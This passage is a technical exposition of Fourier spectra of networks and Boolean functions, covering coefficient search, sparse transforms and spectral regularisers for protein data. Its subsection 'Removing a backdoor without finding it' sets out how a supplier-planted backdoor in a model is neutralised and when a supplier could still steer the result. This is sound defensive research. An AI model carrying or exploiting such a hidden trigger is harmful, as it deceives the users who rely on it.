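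This works well if the important terms have low degree. But the Entacmaea protein has significant coefficients up to degree seven, and an AND of ten inputs spreads its energy over all degrees up to ten.

Even the 79 million estimates for degree five or less contain random errors. If the network's outputs are ±1, the typical error is 1/√18,800, or about 0.007. The squares of these errors add up to roughly 4,200, while the network's total energy is 1, so a prediction of the network's output that used all the estimates would be almost entirely noise. It is much safer to keep only the estimates larger than 0.05 in absolute value, which very probably belong to non-zero coefficients.

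However, a threshold also discards real terms. Four hundred coefficients of 0.05 each would account for all the energy of a network with outputs ±1, and a search at this precision could miss every one. Better algorithms avoid listing every candidate by measuring groups of frequencies at once, but they also work only if the important coefficients are clearly larger than the rest.

### Functions of few inputs

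For some models, we can compute the exact spectrum even with hundreds of inputs. The simplest such models depend on only r of their n inputs. Any frequency that contains one of the other inputs has a coefficient of zero, because flipping that input changes the sign of the parity but not the output. If we know which r inputs matter, we only need to evaluate the model on the 2^r combinations of their values.

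Sums of such functions are also easy to transform, since the transform is linear. Gorji and colleagues point out that a sum of p functions has at most on the order of 2^r₁ + … + 2^r_p nonzero coefficients, where r_i is the number of inputs the i-th function uses. For example, a sum of 50 functions of ten inputs each has at most 51,200 nonzero coefficients, however many inputs there are in total. We can compute them from 51,200 function values if we can evaluate each of the 50 functions separately.

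The earlier network becomes such a sum if we remove its last neuron and add up u₁, u₂ and u₃ instead. The result, v, is the number of false clauses. Each u_i depends on only two inputs, and adding their expansions gives

v = 3/4 + x₂/2 + (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃)/4.

This would be just as easy with thousands of short clauses. The last neuron makes the problem hard because it tests whether v is zero. Working out the result for all strings requires knowing which clauses are false on the same strings. In the table above, two clauses are false at 000, so adding the three fractions of 1/4 counts that string twice.

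Hadfield also distinguishes a single logical formula from a weighted sum of small ones, and notes that the coefficients of a sum generally do not reveal its optimal value. In this example, the formula is satisfiable if and only if the smallest value of v is 0, and finding that minimum is hard in general even when every coefficient of v is known. Some questions about a model can therefore remain hard even when its exact spectrum is known.

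### Decision trees

The spectrum of a decision tree also takes little compute to find, for a slightly different reason. A tree tests one input at a time and outputs the number at the leaf it reaches. A string reaches a leaf at depth d if d conditions on the inputs all hold, so the function that is 1 for these strings and 0 for all others is an AND of d inputs, which has 2^d coefficients of size 2^−d. The whole tree is the sum of these ANDs, weighted by the numbers at the leaves.

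Every string reaches exactly one leaf of a tree, whereas one string can make several clauses false. So we can find the tree's average output by multiplying each leaf's value by 2^(−depth), where depth is the depth of that leaf, and adding up the results.

*Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) gives an example with six leaves and depth three. If b₄ = 1, the output is b₂ OR b₃, and if b₄ = 0, it is b₃ OR NOT b₁. Working out its spectrum gives

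f = 3/4 + x₁/8 − x₂/8 − x₃/4 + x₁x₃/8 − x₂x₃/8 + x₁x₄/8 + x₂x₄/8 + x₁x₃x₄/8 + x₂x₃x₄/8.

The tree splits on b₄ first, but the coefficient at {4} is zero because both branches have an average of 3/4. The tree has ten non-zero coefficients, well below the limit of 49 given by the general formula s · 2^d + 1 for a tree with s leaves and depth d. Since a tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, this limit is never more than the earlier one of about 4^d.

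All ten coefficients are multiples of 1/8. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (2019) shows that for trees of depth d with outputs 0 and 1, every coefficient is a multiple of 2^−d. An estimate that is off by less than half this spacing therefore rounds to the exact value. For depth three, half the spacing is 1/16, so the earlier 4,240 random runs are enough to find any one specified coefficient exactly with 99% confidence.

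An ensemble such as a random forest adds or averages the outputs of many trees, so we add or average their coefficients. With T trees of depth d, the ensemble has on the order of T · 4^d coefficients. Gorji and colleagues note that the number can be lower when trees are unbalanced or terms cancel.

The limit of 4^d is manageable for shallow trees, but at depth 20 it is about a trillion. A tree of that depth with only 1,000 leaves still has a limit of about a billion.

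A researcher can also fit an ensemble of shallow trees to a network's outputs and compute the ensemble's exact spectrum. The coefficients are exact for the trees, but they approximate the network's coefficients only as well as the trees fit the network's outputs.

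## How can the large coefficients be found from queries?

A network whose outputs lie between −1 and 1 has at most 100 coefficients of size 0.1 or more, because its squared coefficients sum to at most 1 by Parseval's identity and each of these contributes at least 0.01. In general, at most 1/τ² coefficients have size τ or more, regardless of the number of inputs n. With query access, we can find these few coefficients among the 2^n frequencies by measuring whole groups of frequencies at once, either by splitting the groups repeatedly or by sorting all frequencies into buckets.

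### The Goldreich-Levin search

Goldreich and Levin published the splitting method in 1989 as part of a proof in cryptography, and Kushilevitz and Mansour then used it to learn decision trees. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) describes the method as a branch-and-bound search, which discards a group of candidate coefficients once it is clear that none of them is large enough.

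The search starts with all frequencies in one group and splits them into those that contain input 1 and those that do not. It estimates the energy of each half and drops any half with too little energy to contain a coefficient of size τ. It then splits the remaining groups by input 2, and so on. After n rounds, each remaining group is a single frequency.

A group that contains a coefficient of size τ has energy of at least τ², so the search never drops it. The groups in each round don't overlap, so their energies sum to at most 1. At most 1/τ² of them can therefore have energy of τ² or more, which keeps the number of surviving groups small.

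A function of four inputs from Li, Bradley and colleagues (2015), in *SPRIGHT*, can serve as an example. If we treat their four coefficients as averages over the cube, which only changes the scale, the function is

f(x) = 2x₂ + 4x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

Suppose we want all coefficients of size 2 or more, so we drop groups with energy below 4. The frequencies that contain input 1 have energy 1 + 1 = 2, so we drop all eight at once. The other eight have energy 4 + 16 = 20. When we split these by input 2, all the energy is in the group whose frequencies contain input 2. Splitting that group by input 3 gives two groups with energies 4 and 16, and splitting those by input 4 leaves the frequencies {2} and {2,3}. We needed ten group energies instead of 16 coefficients. The reduction is small here, but it grows quickly with n.

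### Estimating the energy of a group

After j rounds, all frequencies in a group contain the same set S of the first j inputs, combined with any set T of the remaining inputs. The energy of the group is

W(S) = sum of f̂(S ∪ T)² over all T.

This sum has 2^(n−j) terms, but we can estimate it without knowing any of them. Write an input string as (y, z), where y contains the first j inputs and z contains the rest. For a fixed z, average f(y, z)χ_S(y) over all y. Every parity in the expansion of f is a parity in y times a parity in z, and the averaging removes all terms except those whose part in y is exactly χ_S. This leaves

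F(z) = Σ_T f̂(S ∪ T) χ_T(z).

The coefficients of F are the numbers we want to square and add, so by Parseval's identity the average of F(z)² is W(S). Computing F(z) itself would take 2^j queries. But F(z) is an average over y, and the square of an average is the average of the product of two independent draws. Hence

W(S) = average of f(y, z)χ_S(y) · f(y′, z)χ_S(y′)

over random y, y′ and z. Each pair of queries, with the same z and separately drawn y and y′, gives one number between −1 and 1, and the average of these numbers approaches W(S). In the first round, W({1}) is the influence of input 1.

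### What the search costs

Because the energies are only estimates, the search keeps each group whose estimate is at least τ²/2. If every estimate is within τ²/4 of the true energy, this keeps every group that contains a coefficient of size τ or more. Each group kept has a true energy of at least τ²/4, so at most 4/τ² groups remain after each round. The final list contains every frequency whose coefficient has size τ or more, and none whose coefficient is smaller than τ/2.

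For n = 100 and τ = 0.1, at most 400 groups survive each round. Each splits in two, so the search needs at most 80,000 energy estimates over 100 rounds. By Hoeffding's inequality, 5.3 million pairs of queries per estimate are enough for a 99% chance that all the estimates are accurate enough. All groups in a round can share the same pairs, because S affects only the signs χ_S(y) and χ_S(y′). The total is about 1.1 billion queries, which take 18 minutes at a million per second, plus about seven minutes to average the products at a billion per second. Estimating all 79 million coefficients of degree five or less takes about as long, but the Goldreich-Levin search covers all 2^100 frequencies.

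The method's weakness is that the number of queries grows like 1/τ⁴, because the search has to estimate energies to an accuracy of about τ². For τ = 0.01, the queries alone would take about five months.

### Sorting frequencies into buckets

If the spectrum is sparse, another method needs fewer queries. It measures sums of coefficients instead of sums of squares, and runs the network only on a small, structured set of strings. The method takes b free signs u₁, …, u_b and sets each input x_i to the product of some of them, or to +1 if it uses none. The 2^b settings of the free signs give 2^b strings. Written as bits, these strings form a b-dimensional subspace, because adding two of them modulo 2 gives another one.

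Let g(u) be the network's output for the setting u. To find the spectrum of g, replace each x_i in a parity χ_S(x) by its product of free signs. Signs that appear an even number of times cancel, since u_j² = 1, and what remains is the parity of the signs that appear an odd number of times. Call this set h(S). The expansion of f then becomes

g(u) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_{h(S)}(u),

and collecting the terms with the same parity in u gives

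ĝ(T) = sum of f̂(S) over all S with h(S) = T.

So each of the 2^b coefficients of g is the sum of the network's coefficients over one bucket, the set of all frequencies S with the same h(S). A fast transform of the 2^b outputs gives all the bucket sums in b · 2^b additions. For n = 100 and b = 7, there are 128 buckets with 2^93 frequencies each. But if only 100 of the network's coefficients are non-zero, the average bucket contains less than one of them.

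This identity holds for any function on the cube. HashWH, a training method from Gorji and colleagues, uses it to penalise large spectra, and SPEX uses it on masked prompts.

### Identifying a coefficient that is alone

We can find which frequency a bucket sum came from by running the network on a shifted copy of the strings, in which each input x_i is multiplied by d_i for a fixed string d of signs. Every parity χ_S(x) then gains the factor χ_S(d), so the bucket now contains the sum of the terms f̂(S)χ_S(d). If d flips only input i, this factor is −1 when S contains i and +1 otherwise.

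If a bucket contains a single non-zero coefficient, the bucket's value has the same size in every shifted copy, and its sign changes exactly when the flipped input belongs to S. One shifted copy per input is therefore enough to find S. If two non-zero coefficients a and b fall in the same bucket, their frequencies differ in at least one input. Flipping that input changes the bucket's value from a + b to a − b or its negative, which has a different size, so the collision can be detected.

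The example function has four non-zero coefficients. Let x₃ and x₄ vary freely and fix x₁ and x₂ at +1, so that each bucket contains the frequencies with the same members among inputs 3 and 4. On these strings the function is

f(+1, +1, x₃, x₄) = 2 + 5x₃ + x₃x₄.

Flipping x₁ gives 2 + 3x₃ − x₃x₄, and flipping x₂ instead gives −2 − 3x₃ − x₃x₄. Inputs 3 and 4 need no copies because the bucket already shows whether a frequency contains them.

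| Bucket (members among 3 and 4) | No flip | x₁ flipped | x₂ flipped | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 | −2 | alone: coefficient 2 at {2} |
| 3 only | 5 | 3 | −3 | collision |
| 4 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | empty |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | alone: coefficient 1 at {1,2,3,4} |

To resolve the collision, we group the frequencies differently by letting x₁ and x₂ vary and fixing x₃ and x₄ at +1. The function becomes x₁ + 6x₂ + x₁x₂, so the bucket for "1 only" has the value 1. Flipping x₃ changes the sign of this value and flipping x₄ does not, so the coefficient at {1,3} is 1.

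We can now subtract the term x₁x₃ from the earlier collision, where it contributed 1, −1 and 1 to the three values 5, 3 and −3. This leaves 4, 4 and −4. The sizes now match and only flipping x₂ changes the sign, so the last coefficient is 4 at {2,3}. Li and colleagues call this process peeling, and in larger problems each subtraction can isolate further coefficients.

The two groupings together use 15 of the 16 corners, so for n = 4 they avoid only one network run. For 100 inputs and 100 coefficients, three groupings with 128 buckets each, and a copy for each of the other 93 inputs, need 3 · 128 · 94, or about 36,000, network runs. If the frequencies are random, each coefficient has about a 46% chance of being alone in its bucket in a given grouping, and about an 84% chance of being alone in at least one of the three. Peeling usually isolates the rest. Li and colleagues prove that when k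 is small enough compared with 2^n, three groupings with about 0.41k buckets each are enough to recover all k coefficients with high probability.

### When the frequencies are not random

The proof assumes that the frequencies are uniformly random subsets of the inputs, so with 100 inputs each would contain about 50. Trained networks tend to have large coefficients at low degree instead, and the simple groupings above can work badly for these. If seven of 100 inputs vary, 86% of all pairs of inputs lie entirely outside those seven, and all of these pairs fall into the same bucket.

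ANDs are even harder. An AND of ten inputs is 1 only if all ten equal −1. At least three of the ten are outside the seven inputs that vary, and a shifted copy flips only one of them, so the AND outputs 0 on every query. Its 1,024 coefficients cancel within the buckets, and the function looks like zero.

Three colliding coefficients can also look like a single one. Suppose the terms 1, −x₁ and −x₂ share a bucket. Their sum is −1 with no flip and 1 after flipping either x₁ or x₂, the same values a lone coefficient of −1 at {1,2} would give. Flipping both inputs reveals the collision, because the sum is then 3, while the lone coefficient would give −1.

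Choosing the strings at random helps with all three problems. If each input is a product of randomly chosen free signs, any two frequencies share a bucket with probability only 1/2^b, whatever their degrees. Random shifts flip about half of the inputs, so they sometimes trigger the AND and usually expose a false single coefficient.

### SPRIGHT and a low-degree alternative

SPRIGHT, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, also handles noise in the function values. Noise can change the sign of a bucket, and a single wrong sign gives the wrong frequency. One version of SPRIGHT measures each bucket at many random shifts, flips input i at each, and takes a majority vote on whether the sign changes. Another chooses the shifts so that the signs of a lone coefficient form a codeword of an error-correcting code. Decoding the signs recovers the frequency even if some of them are wrong, and this version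 needs far fewer samples than the first.

By the paper's formulas, recovering 100 coefficients of a function with 100 inputs would take 7.7 million samples with the majority vote and 154,000 with the code. The paper's tests of noise tolerance are much smaller. With 14 inputs and ten coefficients, the majority vote takes 18,816 samples, more than the 16,384 corners of the cube. These tests are evidence that the method tolerates noise, but not that it saves queries. In a separate noiseless test on hypergraphs with 50 to 400 nodes, where the full table is far too large to query, the code version recovered the coefficients from a number of queries proportional to kn.

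*Efficiently Learning Fourier Sparse Set Functions* (Amrollahi, Zandieh and colleagues, 2019) reduces the number of queries further by assuming that all non-zero coefficients have degree at most d. With 100 inputs, a lone coefficient could be at any of 2^100 frequencies, and each shifted copy provides the answer to one yes-or-no question about which, so identifying it takes about 100 copies. If its degree is at most five, only 79 million frequencies are possible, and 27 well-chosen yes-or-no questions could in principle distinguish them.

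The table leaves out constant factors. Here k is the number of non-zero coefficients.

| | Goldreich-Levin search | Li and colleagues | Amrollahi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | n log(n/τ) / τ⁴ | kn with a code, kn² with a majority vote | kd log n |
| Running time | n log(n/τ) / τ⁶ | kn² with a code, kn³ with a majority vote | kn times logarithmic factors |
| Noise or small coefficients | finds every coefficient of size τ or more, whatever the rest | independent Gaussian noise in each value, at a fixed ratio to the signal | robust version makes no statistical assumption about the noise |
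| Frequencies | any | uniformly random | degree at most d |

For a network with a very sparse, low-degree spectrum, the method of Amrollahi and colleagues looks like the best choice. The Goldreich-Levin search is much slower but needs no assumptions about the frequencies, which is an advantage when the network's spectrum is unknown.

### A long tail of small coefficients

Trained networks are rarely exactly sparse, so every bucket contains part of a long tail of small coefficients. No bucket is empty, and even in a bucket with only one large coefficient, the values differ in size between shifted copies. The simple tests would therefore classify every bucket as a collision, and peeling could not start.

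The tail disturbs a bucket by the sum of f̂(S)χ_S(d) over the small coefficients in it. The average of this sum's square over random shifts d is the energy of those coefficients, by Parseval's identity. If the tail has energy ε and spreads evenly over 2^b buckets, the typical disturbance is therefore √(ε/2^b), and halving it takes four times as many buckets. In a network with outputs ±1 and half its energy in the tail, 128 buckets give a disturbance of about 0.06. A coefficient of 0.1 would usually keep the right sign, so a vote over many shifts could identify it. A coefficient of 0.03 would have the wrong sign almost a third of the time, and the vote would need many more shifts.

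The tail also differs from the noise in SPRIGHT's theorem because it is the same in every run. The code version of SPRIGHT repeats the unshifted measurement many times to determine the sign of a coefficient. This works if each measurement has fresh noise, but a network gives the same output every time, so repeating a query adds no information. The majority vote over different random shifts seems safer for networks.

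Errors can also spread through peeling. If we subtract a coefficient with the wrong value, we introduce an error into that coefficient's bucket in every other grouping. If we subtract it at the wrong frequency, we add a false term to buckets that may have been correct.

The robust version from Amrollahi and colleagues has an ℓ₂/ℓ₂ guarantee, which bounds the energy of the error by a constant times the energy outside the k largest coefficients. This bound is useful if the remaining coefficients hold 1% of the energy, but of little use if they hold half. Even then, the Goldreich-Levin search finds every coefficient above its threshold, though those coefficients describe only part of the network.

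### Queries and random examples

All these methods choose the strings on which to run the network. The same problem can be much harder with only a fixed set of random examples. For example, a function might equal the parity χ_S of some of 100 inputs, except that its output is flipped on a random 10% of strings. Its coefficient at S is about 0.8, and all the others are tiny.

S is easy to find with queries. We can test whether it contains input i by running the function on a random string, then again with input i flipped. The outputs should differ if i is in S and agree if it is not. Each output is wrong 10% of the time, so the comparison is wrong 18% of the time, but a majority vote over 50 random strings is almost always right. Testing all 100 inputs this way takes 10,000 queries and finds S with a probability above 99%.

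Random examples practically never include two 100-bit strings that differ in only one place. Gaussian elimination finds S quickly when there are no errors, but it works by combining examples, and each combination makes the errors worse. Multiplying the outputs of 50 examples gives a value whose correlation with the correct one is only 0.8^50, or about 0.00001. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains that cryptographers widely believe no efficient method can learn parities from noisy random examples, which they call the learning parity with noise assumption.

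If we know the degree is at most d, we can estimate all the low-degree coefficients from random examples, but there are about n^d of them. For ±1 functions of degree log₂ n, this takes time of order n^(log n). With queries, the time is polynomial in n, because every non-zero coefficient of such a function has size at least 2/n, which is large enough for the Goldreich-Levin search to find.

This difference makes reading a parity from a network much easier than learning it. Training usually uses only a fixed set of examples, and gradient descent may need a very long time to find S. Once the network computes the parity, anyone who can run it on chosen strings can find S in seconds.

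The advantage of queries over random examples depends on which input distributions the learning method must handle. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Feldman that queries save essentially no running time when the method must work under every distribution. The searches in this section measure coefficients over uniformly random strings. Reing and colleagues alter the Goldreich-Levin search for data that cover only a small part of the cube.

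### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues use the difference between queries and examples to make an untrusted model safe. A supplier can plant a backdoor in a model, so that it is accurate on nearly all inputs but misbehaves on some the supplier has chosen. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to detect backdoors, because earlier work had shown that some are impossible to detect efficiently under standard cryptographic assumptions.

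The user first checks the model's accuracy on labelled random examples, then runs the Goldreich-Levin search on the model to list the frequencies with large coefficients. The user uses only this list from the model and estimates each coefficient again from fresh labelled examples, by averaging the true label times the parity at that frequency. The sum of these parities, weighted by their estimated coefficients, replaces the model. The suspect model is useful only because it answers queries, since finding the right frequencies from labelled examples alone could take far too long.

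The method is secure because every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list. Suppose the non-zero coefficients of a function h all have size at least τ, and both h and the model are within a root-mean-square distance of τ/6 from the labels. The model is then within τ/3 of h, so by Parseval's identity each of its coefficients differs from the corresponding coefficient of h by at most τ/3. The model's coefficients therefore have size at most τ/3 where those of h are zero, and at least 2τ/3 where they are non-zero. A search with a cut-off between these values finds exactly the frequencies of h, so the supplier has no influence on the result except with negligible probability.

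When the user keeps the list of large coefficients and discards the network, a hidden trigger disappears because its coefficients are small. Suppose a model with outputs ±1 flips its answer when 14 particular inputs all equal −1. This happens on one string in 16,384 and changes each coefficient by at most 2/16,384, or about 0.0001, which is far below the cut-off. Any correct behaviour that the original model showed only on rare inputs disappears too.

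For outputs of ±1 and τ = 0.1, the accuracy requirement allows the model to be wrong on at most 7 inputs in 100,000. Goldwasser and colleagues show why their technique can't allow much more error. If the permitted mean squared error were τ², a supplier could remove one of two coefficients of size τ and still pass the accuracy check. The search would miss the removed frequency, so the supplier could choose which part of the function the user loses.

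The theorem also needs uniformly random inputs and true labels that are close to a function with no small non-zero coefficients. Shallow decision trees and functions of a few inputs meet this last condition, but there is little reason to expect that most real classification tasks do. Goldwasser and colleagues support their results with proofs, not experiments, and describe them as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. Even in favourable cases, an "efficient" search can be slow. For functions of 128 inputs and degree seven, τ is 1/64. The model must then be wrong on fewer than two inputs in a million, and the Goldreich-Levin search with the estimates above would take about three trillion queries, or a month at a million queries a second.

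## How can the spectrum be kept sparse during training?

A network trained on few examples often learns false low-degree coefficients, and a later search for large coefficients returns them along with the real ones. We can discourage the false ones during training by adding a regulariser, a penalty that grows with the size of the coefficients, to the training loss. Computing this penalty exactly requires the network's output on all 2^n inputs at every step, so researchers have looked for approximations that need less computation.

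### Penalising every coefficient

Aghazadeh, Nisonoff and colleagues (2021) introduced the exact version, Epistatic Net, in *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks*. At each training step, they run the network on the whole cube, compute its spectrum with the fast transform, and use gradient descent to reduce

training error + λ · Σ_S |f̂(S)|.

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper uses the unitary scaling, so its penalty weight α corresponds to λ = α√(2^n). For α = 0.1 and 13 inputs, λ is about 9. The paper adds the penalty to the sum of the squared errors over the training examples, not to their average.

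The most direct penalty would be the number of non-zero coefficients, but this number stays the same under almost any small change to the weights, so gradient descent can't reduce it. The sum of squared coefficients has a useful gradient, but by Parseval's identity it equals the average squared output, so penalising it favours small outputs rather than sparse spectra.

Suppose the target is the parity of some of ten binary inputs, and the training set contains 200 of the 1,024 possible input strings. A network that computes the parity has zero training error, and so does one that has memorised the 200 answers and outputs 0 on every other string.

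| | Non-zero coefficients | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| computes the parity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| memorises 200 answers | more than 900 | 0.2 | about 10 |

Penalising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values favours the parity over memorising, whereas penalising the sum of their squares would favour memorising. Neither sum depends on the parity's degree, so Epistatic Net doesn't favour low-degree parities, although gradient descent may still find them first.

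The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that survive. If the training data covered the whole cube and the error were the mean squared error, we could choose each coefficient separately. Target coefficients with magnitude below λ/2 would become zero, and the rest would move towards zero by λ/2.

Penalising the network's weights takes much less computation than penalising its Walsh-Hadamard coefficients, but it has a different effect because the coefficients depend on the weights in a complicated way. Aghazadeh and colleagues tried several weight penalties on different layers and found that none performed as well as Epistatic Net. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent only in special designs whose trainable parameters are themselves coefficients, as *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (2026) notes for a penalty on squares.

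Aghazadeh and colleagues consider Epistatic Net intractable above 25 inputs, and Gorji and colleagues put the limit at 20.

### Splitting the problem in two

For more inputs, Aghazadeh and colleagues developed EN-S. It is based on the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard optimisation problem into two easier ones. The idea is to keep a separate list u of coefficients next to the network and require the two to agree. The penalty applies only to the list, and the training error applies only to the network. Each round has three steps:

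1. Hold the list fixed and train the network to fit the data while staying close to the list.
2. Hold the network fixed and find a sparse list that stays close to the network.
3. Add the remaining difference between the network and the list to a running total γ, which corrects both steps in the next round.

An example with one coefficient c shows why the running total is necessary. Let the training error be (c − 1)² and the penalty |c|. Their sum is smallest at c = 1/2. If we measure closeness by the squared difference, step 1 minimises (c − 1)² + (c − u + γ)², which gives c = (1 + u − γ)/2. Step 2 minimises |u| + (c + γ − u)², which gives u = c + γ − 1/2, or 0 if this is negative. The rounds below start from u = γ = 0.

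| Round | c in the network | u in the list | γ after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 7/16 | 7/16 | 1/2 |

Both values approach the correct answer of 1/2. Without γ, the process would stop after the first round with 1/2 in the network and 0 in the list.

If the full spectrum replaced c, each step would still involve 2^n numbers. EN-S avoids this by comparing outputs instead of coefficients. By Parseval's identity, the network and the list have similar spectra if they give similar outputs over the cube, and a sample of strings is enough to estimate that similarity. In step 1, EN-S trains the network for one epoch. In step 2, it runs SPRIGHT, the peeling algorithm of Li and colleagues, on the same sample of strings to find the large coefficients.

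The paper's formula for step 2 of the exact method sets coefficients below ρ/(2α) to zero, but this cut-off is wrong. Minimising the paper's expression, in which the squared difference has weight ρ/2, gives α/ρ, which grows with the penalty as it should. The example above has α = 1 and ρ = 2, so its cut-off is 1/2. The error doesn't affect EN-S, which uses peeling for step 2.

EN-S still takes a lot of computation. Gorji and colleagues point out that it has to run the network on its whole sample at every gradient step and run SPRIGHT once per epoch. For the protein GB1, the sample contains 215,040 strings. Even after the researchers moved part of the computation to a graphics processor, the sparse transform took more than half of the running time.

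### Penalising bucket sums

Sparsity can be penalised without identifying which frequencies have large coefficients, so HashWH, a method by Gorji and colleagues, performs only the first stage of a sparse transform. It runs the network 2^b times, with each input set to a random product of b free signs, to compute 2^b bucket sums. It then penalises the total of their absolute values instead of Σ_S |f̂(S)|.

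The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values (the triangle inequality). Applying this to each bucket and adding over all buckets gives

Σ_buckets |sum of f̂(S) in the bucket| ≤ Σ_S |f̂(S)|.

The HashWH penalty is therefore at most the full penalty, and it equals the full penalty exactly when no bucket contains coefficients of opposite signs.

Majority of three bits has coefficients 1/2 at {1}, {2} and {3} and −1/2 at {1,2,3}, so its full penalty is 2. Suppose HashWH draws x₁ = u₁, x₂ = u₁ and x₃ = u₂. The coefficients at {1} and {2} share a bucket and add up to 1, which equals their contribution to the full penalty. The coefficients at {3} and {1,2,3} share another bucket and cancel, so they add nothing to the HashWH penalty, which is only 1.

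If coefficients of opposite sign share a bucket and don't cancel completely, the penalty can push one of them away from zero. For example, 0.5 and −0.3 sum to 0.2. Gradient descent reduces this sum by lowering both coefficients, which makes the second more negative.

Redrawing the free-sign products at every step prevents such errors from building up. If the products were fixed, the same pair of coefficients could stay hidden from the penalty throughout training. Redrawing them gives any two coefficients a 1/2^b chance of sharing a bucket at each step, which is less than 1% for b = 7. In most of the other steps, the penalty pushes both coefficients towards zero.

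Gorji and colleagues state that k important coefficients in 2^b buckets have an expected (k − 1)²/2^b collisions. But their proof sums the probability 1/2^b over all k(k − 1) ordered pairs, so the result should be k(k − 1)/2^b, or half that if each pair is counted once. For 25 coefficients and 128 buckets, the printed formula gives 4.5, the corrected one 4.7, and the count of distinct pairs 2.3. The error is harmless because all three numbers are inversely proportional to the number of buckets.

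The chance that a particular important coefficient collides with any of the others is more useful for choosing b. It is at most (k − 1)/2^b. With k = 25, this bound is 19% for b = 7, 2.3% for b = 10 and 0.3% for b = 13.

The number of buckets also determines how strongly HashWH discourages dense spectra. The parity in the earlier example has a penalty of 1 for any b, because its one coefficient is always alone in its bucket. For the network that memorises 200 answers, rough estimates are as follows.

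| Penalty | Network runs per step | Penalty for memorising |
|---|---|---|
| HashWH, b = 5 | 32 | about 2 |
| HashWH, b = 7 | 128 | about 4 |
| HashWH, b = 8 | 256 | about 5 |
| full spectrum | 1,024 | about 10 |

By Parseval's identity, the HashWH penalty can't exceed √(2^b) times the root-mean-square output on the strings it uses. Once a spectrum has many more than 2^b coefficients of similar size, adding more hardly changes the penalty. With 128 buckets (b = 7), the penalty is therefore about the same for a network with a million small coefficients as for one with a billion.

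### The cost for 236 inputs

The larger fluorescent protein, avGFP, has 236 binary inputs. Gorji and colleagues estimate that EN-S with 2^7 buckets per grouping runs the network on about as many strings per step as HashWH with b = 18.

| Method | Network runs per training step |
|---|---|
| Epistatic Net | 1.1 × 10⁷¹ |
| EN-S with 2^7 buckets | about 262,000 |
| HashWH, b = 16 | 65,536 |
| HashWH, b = 10 | 1,024 |
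| HashWH, b = 7 | 128 |

In the avGFP experiments, Gorji and colleagues tried b = 7, 10, 13 and 16, so HashWH needed between 4 and 2,048 times fewer runs than EN-S. They report that HashWH also predicted brightness more accurately. They used a narrower network for this protein because EN-S would not otherwise have fit on their graphics processor.

### Tests with ten inputs

Gorji and colleagues tested each regulariser in the ten-input experiment where an ordinary network had failed to learn the high-degree terms. With the full penalty, the network learned all five target coefficients perfectly. EN-S and HashWH also learned high-degree terms, and HashWH improved as b increased from 5 to 7 and 8.

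The regularised networks also had fewer false coefficients. Gorji and colleagues measured the energy of the error in the spectrum, divided by the energy of the target. For the ordinary network, this error was much larger over the whole spectrum than over the five target frequencies alone, while for the regularised networks the two errors were similar. Among the methods that can handle more inputs, HashWH with enough buckets had the smallest error at every degree. With training sets of 100 or 400 strings, the ordinary network sometimes did as well as HashWH on the target frequencies, but its error over the whole spectrum was always larger.

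This is the clearest evidence that the penalty works as intended, because the researchers could check every coefficient. But they chose the strength of the penalty using the other 824 strings of the cube. Someone with only 200 labelled strings would have to choose it with far less information.

### Tests with up to 100 inputs

For larger tests, Gorji and colleagues created targets with 25 frequencies of degree one to five and random coefficients. The networks had 25, 50 or 100 inputs and trained on between 625 and 20,000 examples. HashWH predicted new strings better than both an ordinary network and EN-S for every number of inputs and training set size. More buckets almost always helped. For the same accuracy, HashWH was orders of magnitude faster than EN-S.

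EN-S was hardly better than no regulariser, which is surprising after its success with ten inputs. One possible reason is that SPRIGHT's guarantees assume an exactly sparse spectrum with random frequencies, while a partly trained network has a dense spectrum, mostly of low degree. Another is that EN-S uses the same strings throughout, so the network can learn to match a sparse function only on those strings. Running HashWH without redrawing would help separate the two explanations.

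Even the best networks missed around half of the variance with 50 and 100 inputs, where the plots extend only to an R² of about 0.5. With 100 inputs and 20,000 examples, we could instead estimate all 79 million coefficients of degree five or less directly in under half an hour. If the target has variance 1, terms larger than 0.05 would stand out clearly from the random errors, and such terms typically account for more than 99% of the variance in targets like these.

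The direct search is therefore the better choice when the target is known to be sparse and to have degree at most five. *Spectral Regularization Allows Data-frugal Learning over Combinatorial Spaces* argues for regularised networks on the grounds that real functions often have additional structure, which networks can learn but a sparse list of coefficients cannot describe. These artificial targets have no such structure, so they can't test that argument.

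### Proteins and a graphics-processor program

Aghazadeh and colleagues first tested Epistatic Net on four sets of bacterial measurements. In each, the five largest coefficients explain more than 80% of the variance. When the network trained on 31% of the sequences, the penalty raised R² on new sequences by more than 0.1. But these problems are tiny, with five mutations and 32 possible sequences, so the network trained on about ten sequences.

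They then trained on 20 to 100 of the 8,192 variants of the Entacmaea protein. The penalty again raised R² by more than 0.1 at every training size, and an ordinary network needed up to three times as many examples to reach an R² of 0.7. Their validation set was the same size as the training set, which is more realistic than Gorji and colleagues' setup. EN-S did slightly worse than the exact penalty but beat the ordinary network when it sampled only 1,678 strings, about a fifth of the cube.

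The gains were smaller on the larger proteins. EN-S raised R² on GB1 by about 0.035 with 2,000 training examples. The difference on avGFP was also small, which Aghazadeh and colleagues attribute to single mutations explaining most of the data. They repeated these two experiments only three times, compared with 20 times for the smaller ones.

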